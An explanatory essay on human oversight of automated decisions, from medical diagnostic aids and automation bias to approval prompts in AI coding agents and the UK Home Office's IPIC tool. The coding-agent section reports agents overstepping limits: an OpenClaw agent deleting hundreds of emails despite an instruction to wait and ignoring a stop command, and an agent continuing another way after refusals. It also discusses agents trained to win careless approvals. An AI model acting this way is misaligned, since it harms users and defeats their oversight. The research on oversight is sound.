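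In the first block, participants would have scored 90% by copying the aid. In the last block every verdict was wrong, so their accuracy of 58% was the share of wrong verdicts they rejected. Tossing a coin would have rejected 50%. Accuracy without the aid did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so participants could still classify the sounds and the last ten were not clearly harder.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth sound, their trust in the aid. Between the first and last blocks, average confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.04 out of 5. Average trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03, where 3 meant "neutral", even though the aid was wrong every time in the last block.

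Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said afterwards, unprompted, that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said so. Some must therefore have rejected wrong verdicts without realising that the aid was failing, much as Allegheny County's call workers may have done with wrong risk scores.

Real malfunctions may be harder to spot than this one, because they can be subtle or come and go. Doctors at work are also tired and short of time, but they can examine the patient and look at other results, which the participants could not. The blocks always came in the same order, so Schlicker and colleagues can't fully separate the effects of the aid's decline from those of a long session. They also can't tell how much of the result in the last block came from the wrong verdicts and how much from the mismatched pictures.

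### Why judging first did not help

Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice is a form of cognitive forcing, a design technique that makes users think before they can accept a recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help, but in the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

Individual scores varied widely. A simple 95% interval for that gap, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 27 points in favour of seeing the verdict first to 2 points in favour of judging first. This is weak evidence that judging first did harm, and there is no sign that it helped. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that clinicians gained more from AI when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first.

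In the last block, anyone who changed an answer to match the aid replaced a right answer with a wrong one. A loss of self-confidence may explain why people did this. Among those who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell before their trust in the aid did, although the answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to question their own judgement rather than the aid.

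That was reasonable given the information they had. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, the aid really is 96% accurate, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 22% of the sounds, and the aid will be right in 86% of those disagreements, so the doctor should usually accept its answer. If the aid's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree about half of the sounds, and the doctor will be right in 80% of the disagreements.

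A single disagreement looks the same to the doctor in both situations. How often the doctor and the aid disagree is a better clue. In ten sounds, disagreements would rise from about two to five, and to eight when the aid is always wrong. People who judged first had this clue because they had committed to an answer each time, but only three of the 24 reported the decline unprompted. A running count of disagreements on the screen might have helped them more than judging first did, but Schlicker and colleagues did not test one.

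Even a careful doctor may see too few cases to notice a smaller decline. If an aid's accuracy falls from 96% to 90%, the expected number of errors in 50 cases rises from two to five, but the doctor still has an 11% chance of seeing two or fewer. The decline is easier to detect in 1,000 pooled cases, where a hospital can expect 100 errors instead of 40. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for monitoring.

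The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can happen without that monitoring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), reports that hundreds of US hospitals adopted the tool before anyone had evaluated it independently. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

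### Earlier experiments with planted errors

Research on automation bias began in aviation and later moved into medicine. In a well-known 2023 experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays using BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each X-ray. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

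| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures may understate how often radiologists rejected a wrong suggestion, because they could reject it and still choose another wrong category.

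The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. Some of the 12 X-rays may therefore have been difficult even without the bad advice, which would make the effect of that advice look larger than it was. Sánchez points out that the 30% error rate was also far above that of systems in clinical use. In addition, no patient depended on the answers.

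Two smaller experiments did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). The AI raised false alarms on some scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each level had only three readers, so the difference between levels is uncertain.

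The other experiment tested how readers performed when the AI missed cancers. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but 39% when they used an AI system that had failed to flag them. A doctor can look at a false alarm and decide whether it makes sense, but when the system misses something, nothing on the screen prompts the doctor to look again.

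Some of this may have little to do with machines. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

### A trial in which working with AI helped

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports much better results from a trial with 70 US physicians. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other physicians marked the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which had involved AI.

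The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to collaborate. It analysed the case, set out where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the physician's, and criticised each diagnosis. The physician could then question it. Some physicians saw the AI's analysis first, while others answered using ordinary medical references and then consulted the AI.

Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered before them and 82% when it answered after them, compared with 75% for those using only ordinary references. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. With only 30 answers from the AI alone, the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference.

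The 75% came from the initial answers of the physicians who consulted the AI second. Part of their improvement may therefore have come from looking at the case again, which can help even without AI. The physicians who saw the AI first did even better, and this objection does not apply to them because they were a separate group.

An earlier trial with the same cases found almost no benefit from giving physicians ordinary GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new collaborative design, since the AI alone was no better than before. But their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

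Order mattered more for the decisions that would affect a patient most. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it after making their own initial diagnoses. This may be partly because the AI seems to have repeated the physician's diagnoses when given them, despite instructions to work independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when they were included in its input, and 3% of the time when its list was generated first.

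A second opinion is of little use if it only repeats the first. Having the physician judge first could still be worthwhile if the software saved its own analysis before receiving the physician's answer. This would not have helped the heart-sound participants, because their aid's verdicts were fixed and their answers could not affect them.

### Error rates, tasks and reasons

The three main experiments differ in several ways at once.

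| Experiment | Wrong advice | Task | What the doctor could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 10% of verdicts at first, 100% at the end | Normal or abnormal heart sound | A one-word verdict and the recording |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after ten right suggestions | Category of a breast X-ray | A suggested category and the X-ray |
| Everett and colleagues | None planted; AI alone scored 87% | Diagnosis and next steps for a written case | Evidence for and against each diagnosis, with criticisms |

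The aid's error rate probably explains most of the contrast, because a tendency to follow advice does much less damage when most of the advice is good. The inexperienced radiologists were right 80% of the time after correct suggestions and 20% after wrong ones. If they kept responding the same way, they would be right about 62% of the time overall with an aid that was wrong in 30% of cases, and 77% with one that was wrong in 5%.

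Large trials of working systems fit this explanation. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their workload was 44% lower. Readers using AI may still miss some of the cancers it overlooks, but the additional cancers they find can outweigh these. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

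An AI's reasons can help a doctor catch its errors if they are easy to check. One participant in the GPT-4 trial noticed that the AI had described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. A one-word verdict gives a doctor nothing to compare with the notes in this way. But Sánchez suggests that checking an entire diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas someone reading an image can quickly inspect a spot the AI has marked on it.

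Written advice can mislead doctors too. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received a language model's suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the unmodified suggestions. The training did not prevent this harm, though it may have reduced it, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial can't show how physicians would have coped if the AI had started to fail.

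### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

Reviews of such experiments seem to disagree about whether AI helps, partly because they use different comparisons. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons for 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which expresses them in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be combined.

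People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows how both can be true. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73% and people using the AI 69%. The AI helped them, but they sometimes overruled it when it was right. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it.

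Across the experiments, a person and an AI together outperformed either alone when the person was the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). A diagnostic aid that grows less accurate complicates this, because a doctor who was less accurate than the aid in January may be more accurate than it by March without knowing it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. They again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because the rest had not tested the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked just 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

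Medical reviews show a similar split:

- Compared with clinicians alone, those with AI found 79% of cancers on scans instead of 66% in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, which pooled 23 studies. They also raised fewer false alarms, though the review did not find the overall gain in accuracy statistically significant.
- Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reported benefits from teams, but usually on short-term measures of a task and not on patients' health.
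- Compared with the better of the clinician and the language model, teams were not reliably superior, according to the account in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) of a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

If a doctor will make the diagnosis in any case, what matters is whether the doctor does better with the aid than without it. If a hospital could let the AI work alone, it also needs to know whether a doctor using the AI does better than the AI alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose the same two standards for oversight, and their participants met neither consistently. With the good aid, participants did worse than the aid alone, and with the bad ones they did worse than people without help.

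People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team. An AI system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists by one measure, but seeing its results did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave its advice too little weight, as Penda's officers did with many of AI Consult's warnings. Telling doctors to be more sceptical could therefore make them less accurate when the aid is good.

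Feedback might help doctors learn when to be sceptical. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions with feedback on the right answers. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the 95% interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). None of the experiments had randomly varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain the pattern.

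An AI system's labels can sway doctors even when the doctors have seen outcomes that contradict them. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which an AI system classified patients who had a fictitious disease as highly or weakly sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors who had seen the results judged it more effective for patients labelled highly sensitive.

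Another approach is to combine the answers of several people and several AI systems, instead of asking one person to accept or reject advice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that this produced the most reliable diagnoses of written cases, because people and AI make different errors. If an aid fails, the other members of the group can outvote it even if nobody has noticed the failure. But hospitals would have to pay several doctors to judge each case, and the researchers have not tested the method on patients.

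### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

In the heart-sound experiment, people had the skill to do better than the failing aid but didn't rely on it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can also take away the skill itself. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when these failed. Her argument runs as follows:

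1. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person.
2. They leave the person to watch the machine and to handle whatever it can't.
3. People are poor at watching for rare events, and they can't easily check a machine that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.
4. Taking over requires skill, which people keep by practising, and the machine now does the work that gave them practice.
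5. Operators take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than they did for routine work.

Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated system are still using skills from when they did the work themselves. Their successors won't have that experience. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

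A 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues offers early evidence of such a loss in medicine. Doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

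Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were similar, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas that they would previously have found.

Sánchez calls this only an early signal, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season or other changes at the centres may have affected the results. Three months is too short to show whether a loss would last. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the AI's prompts. If so, they might recover quickly after a reminder, whereas a loss of skill would need retraining. A stronger study would give AI to a random half of the doctors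 for a year and then test everyone without it.

Even if the whole fall is real, hospitals should not necessarily remove the AI. In two randomised trials, similar systems raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points while they were in use. In the trial that reported sizes, the increase came mostly from small growths. If detection rose by 9 points whenever the AI was on and fell by 6 whenever it was off, doctors would find more adenomas overall as long as they used it in more than 40% of examinations. Patients would lose out when the system was unavailable, and perhaps when it was running but not working properly.

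Judging first might be worth keeping for this reason, even though it did not help people catch the failing heart-sound aid. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular independent assessments could preserve diagnostic skill, though they would take time. Among physicians in the GPT-4 trial who followed the instructions, those who judged first took about a minute and a half longer per case. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether judging first protects diagnostic skill.

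## Approval prompts in an AI coding agent

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by taking a series of actions itself. If a developer asks it to fix a bug in an online shop, it might search the project's files, edit several of them, install a missing package, run the tests and edit again if a test fails. Some of its commands could delete files, change a live database or send data to another computer.

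Many agents therefore pause before such actions and show the developer an approval prompt. She can usually allow the command once, allow similar commands from now on, or refuse. To answer well, she has to work out what the command will do, whether that is safe, and whether the task needs it. She may answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

Approval prompts often give the user little information to base a decision on. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. In 31 of the 290 incident reports analysed in that paper, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the user's files. In 80, the user had switched on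 automatic approval.

Refusing a request may not be enough to keep the agent within the user's limits. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then continued in another way. The developer could not tell whether it was still within those limits.

### Testing whether people read the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

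The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. These settings give developers effective control over the agent, and developers use that control to remove their own oversight.

To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text was different.

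Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check caught 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic made that check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The study's design raises larger doubts. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the results to justify the new default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer who has spent a month on a project might notice a command that would delete it, in which case 13.6% is too low. The figure could also be too high, because real dangers are often less obvious than the planted command and people may take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated.

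The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people, and Anthropic does not say how it decided when the command would appear. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and Anthropic did not randomly assign users to either method. Anthropic still recommends manual approval for high-stakes changes to live systems. Developers may have kept it for their riskiest work, and that alone could produce a gap in the same direction.

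In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post that shares Anthropic's title, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than asking people to approve everything. He also points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

There is little independent evidence on the 13.6% figure itself, but other researchers have found the same habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for when people answer so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns companies against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because users may just be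 tired or facing a deadline.

### Why the approval rate says so little

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. But most commands are safe, so careful users would also approve nearly all of them. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each answer 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts rejected | Safe prompts rejected | Approval rate |
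|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches 95% of dangerous prompts | 95 | 205 | 97% |
| Catches 13.6% of dangerous prompts | about 14 | 287 | 97% |
| Rejects 3% of prompts at random | 3 | 297 | 97% |

The last three reviewers have the same approval rate, although one lets through 5 dangerous commands and another 97. The perfect reviewer approves more than any of them. Telling staff to approve less would therefore push them away from perfect performance.

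Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal against background noise, separates the two kinds of mistake. Here a dangerous command is the signal and a safe one is the noise. Rejecting a dangerous command is a hit, approving it is a miss, and rejecting a safe command is a false alarm. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines the hit rate as the number of hits divided by the number of trials with a signal. For approval prompts, that is the catch rate:

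- Catch rate = dangerous prompts rejected ÷ all dangerous prompts.
- False rejection rate = safe prompts rejected ÷ all safe prompts.

The third reviewer has a catch rate of 13.6% and a false rejection rate of 2.9% (287 of 9,900). Anthropic did not publish false rejection rates for its testers or the automated check. This is a serious gap, because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

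The two rates together show whether a reviewer is good at telling commands apart or merely quick to refuse. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes both qualities. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average signal and the average noise as the person perceives them, in standard deviations. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before treating something as a signal. If perceptions follow a bell curve, then

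*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate),

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the curve. For the third reviewer this gives −1.10 − (−1.90) = 0.80, which is low but better than random rejection, where *d′* is 0. If this reviewer became more suspicious without getting any better at reading commands, *d′* would stay at 0.80. Catching half of the dangerous commands would then mean rejecting about 21% of the safe ones, or roughly 2,100 prompts. Few developers would put up with that, so telling people to be more careful is unlikely to be enough.

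Employers could measure how often developers catch errors by planting known ones, both regularly and in one-off studies. But a score from a few planted errors is unreliable. A developer who catches half of all errors on average has about a 17% chance of catching three or fewer out of ten. The planted errors also need to be as rare and as subtle as real ones. If they are frequent, developers start looking for them, and the results no longer show how carefully they normally review approval prompts.

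### How the design of agents wears down attention

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies design agents makes poor oversight likely. The user has to do her own work and also check the agent's. The agent produces plans, commands and code faster than she can read them, and it requests approval when it needs an answer, whether or not she has followed the earlier steps. After many routine prompts, she approves by habit. Because she watches instead of writing code, she knows less about the state of the project, and over time she may lose the skill needed to check the agent's work.

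Developers of agents often treat users' approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve confident summaries and simplified plans without reading them closely, training on those approvals could make later agents produce more of them. Users would then have even less reason to check carefully. Thumbs-up ratings may have affected ChatGPT in a similar way, but an agent's users are approving actions rather than rating responses.

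Mitchell and her co-authors support some of these steps better than others. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's study fits the account of fatigue, with the reservations above. Mitchell and her co-authors describe the training loop only as a possibility and do not show it happening in any agent. Their summary, "oversight degrades the overseer", also combines fatigue, which a break may relieve, with loss of skill, which requires practice to restore.

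They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent prompts her to authorise actions while she keeps track of a plan that is already running. They agree that better explanations would help but doubt they would be enough, since a tired person may not read them and can be misled by them.

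Some of their proposed remedies change the software. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and show all its changes together, or ask the user for her own view before giving its recommendation. Asking doctors to judge first did not help them catch a failing heart-sound aid, so the second idea needs testing with agents. Other remedies are up to employers:

- Schedule breaks, and move people between tasks.
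- Have somebody who gains nothing from approval do the reviewing.
- Drop output targets that reward fast clicking.
- Plant errors, and give a reviewer who misses them a break or retraining.

Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They report no trial of their full set of proposals, but other researchers have tested several ways of asking for approval.

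### Prompts that explain the consequences

An approval prompt that shows only the next step can hide the danger. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the individual invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the user would have to remember the earlier steps to see the problem.

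The researchers assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four versions of the prompt, 20 to each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
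| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

People using the last version were better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and did not simply refuse more often. By the formula above, *d′* rises from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8. Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Stating the combined effect seemed to reduce unsafe approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points between the last two versions, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they did not register it in advance.

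Even with the plainest prompt, the volunteers' catch rate was more than three times that of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that reviewing was the volunteers' only task, and they had 12 decisions to make, half of them involving danger. At work, danger is rare and the developer is trying to finish something else. At the volunteers' speeds, reviewing 100 of the better prompts would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the fullest version, so companies would probably need to show fewer of them.

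### Approving a plan and checking along the way

An agent can ask for approval less often if people approve a plan before it starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions during execution, some could do both and some neither.

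Editing helped with the worst plan, which combined two actions in one step. Its average quality rose from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4 out of 5, and the share of participants who ended with the right result rose from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But three of the plans were already perfect, and editing lowered their average scores to between 4.3 and 4.8. Editing also increased mental effort and did not make people better at judging which plans to trust.

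An agent can make mistakes even when its plan is correct. In one travel task the plan was correct, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary while carrying it out, so approving the plan would not have exposed the mistake. Only 3–6% of participants got the right result when they could not intervene during execution, compared with 22–23% when they could.

Developers may rely on a coding agent's plan when they check the finished work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that participants often treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. The developers put much of their effort into planning with the agent. They questioned its proposals, sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves, and split the work into small parts that they could test separately.

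Joint planning gives developers more influence than a yes-or-no prompt, and it may explain some of the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject. A person can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach, so that figure doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure whether joint planning led to better software. Twelve of the 17 developers they interviewed worked at the researchers' company, and the interviews took place in summer 2025, when agents were less capable.

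Few of these developers watched an agent while it worked, and watching has its own drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), supervising agents as they operated websites helped people avoid manipulative page designs. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions as a result.

Checkpoints mean that people don't have to watch an agent constantly. An agent that takes 30 steps, with a 3% chance of an error at each, has about a 60% chance of making at least one error. If the first error comes at step 4 and the user checks only at the end, she may have to redo the 26 steps after it. A check after step 10 would reduce that to six. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time, including the time people spend checking.

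In one experiment, 48 people tried both reviewing an agent's work at checkpoints and checking it only at the end. Checkpoints cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred them. An agent can delete a database between two checkpoints, but the experiment did not compare checkpoints with a prompt before every risky action. It measured time and preference, so it can't show whether checkpoints prevent more harm.

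People can also interrupt an agent at any time, but they have to know when to do so. In a pilot study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over.

Experience may help users oversee an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this as a sign that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. That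 is plausible, but interruption counts, like approval rates, leave out errors that nobody noticed.

### An agent that deleted email after an instruction to ask first

Interrupting an agent also works only if it stops. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to their email and other services. ASCII.jp's *メタの“AI安全性”責任者、AIエージェントにメールを全部消されそうになる* dates her post to 23 February. Several outlets reported the incident, but they all relied on her posts and screenshots.

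Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down its processes. By then it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

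Yue blames the size of the real inbox. An agent can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and when the space fills up, it compresses earlier text. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this compression loses detail, and Yue believes that it lost her instruction to wait.

The agent's own account is poor evidence of why it deleted the emails. In the screenshots quoted by Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent replied that it remembered the researcher's instruction and had violated it. But she had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the agent could have given that answer even if it no longer had the original.

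Yue's instruction to ask first resembled an approval prompt, but it was only text in the conversation and depended on the model continuing to follow it. A prompt enforced by the software would have held back each deletion until she clicked, regardless of what remained in the model's context. The agent later saved the rule in a file that survives compression of the conversation, so the rule is harder to lose but still depends on the model following it.

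Limiting the agent's access would have been safer. Willison is looking for ways to run agents without the data or tools that could cause harm. If OpenClaw had been able to read the inbox but not change it, it could have suggested deletions for Yue to make.

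## Immigration and insurance decisions that a person signs

In the UK Home Office's case tool, IPIC, and the American insurer Cigna's claims system, PxDx, software selects the cases and a person signs the decisions. While a developer who approves a bad command usually damages her own project, an immigration official who accepts a bad recommendation or an insurance company's doctor who signs a bad denial harms somebody else, who may not know that software was involved.

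### What an official does in IPIC

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, has used it since 2019–2020. Eastern Eye (2024) reported that it covered removal cases among about 41,000 asylum seekers.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests before it received documents about how the tool works. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, training materials mention deportations, the conditions of immigration bail, and the scheme that lets EU citizens stay in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office still refused to say which actions and decisions the tool makes recommendations about, arguing that migrants could use the information to game the system.

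One of the training documents, the Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), is for staff who deal with people who have to report regularly to the authorities. They work through these steps:

1. The official chooses a region, then filters the cases by proposed action and reporting date. She can also filter by nationality and reporting centre.
2. She sees a list of recommended cases, with each person's ID number, gender and nationality, and starts at the top.
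3. She opens a case and reads the data on several tabs, including one on vulnerability. She must also look the person up in the Home Office's main case records and read the notes there.
4. She accepts the recommendation, rejects it or places it on hold.
5. If she accepts, she clicks to confirm. She then has to book the action herself in the main case records.
6. If she rejects, she must tick at least one reason from a list before confirming. If none of them fits, she ticks "reason not listed" and writes an explanation. Otherwise writing is optional, though the Home Office calls it desirable.

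The official must tick a reason to reject a case or place it on hold, but she can accept a case without giving one. The record of a rejection therefore always includes a reason. Afterwards she can find the case under a tab for accepted, rejected or held cases.

IPIC may involve no machine learning, although journalists and campaigners call it an AI tool. The Home Office told the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that IPIC is part of its Business Rules programme, and the training guide describes each action as a set of high-level rules about who might be suitable for it. Either way, an official deciding whether to trust a recommendation faces much the same problem.

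### Why unequal effort favours acceptance

Privacy International argues that the design pushes officials towards accepting the tool's recommendations, because they have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. It also asks what would stop officials with heavy targets and a backlog of cases from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

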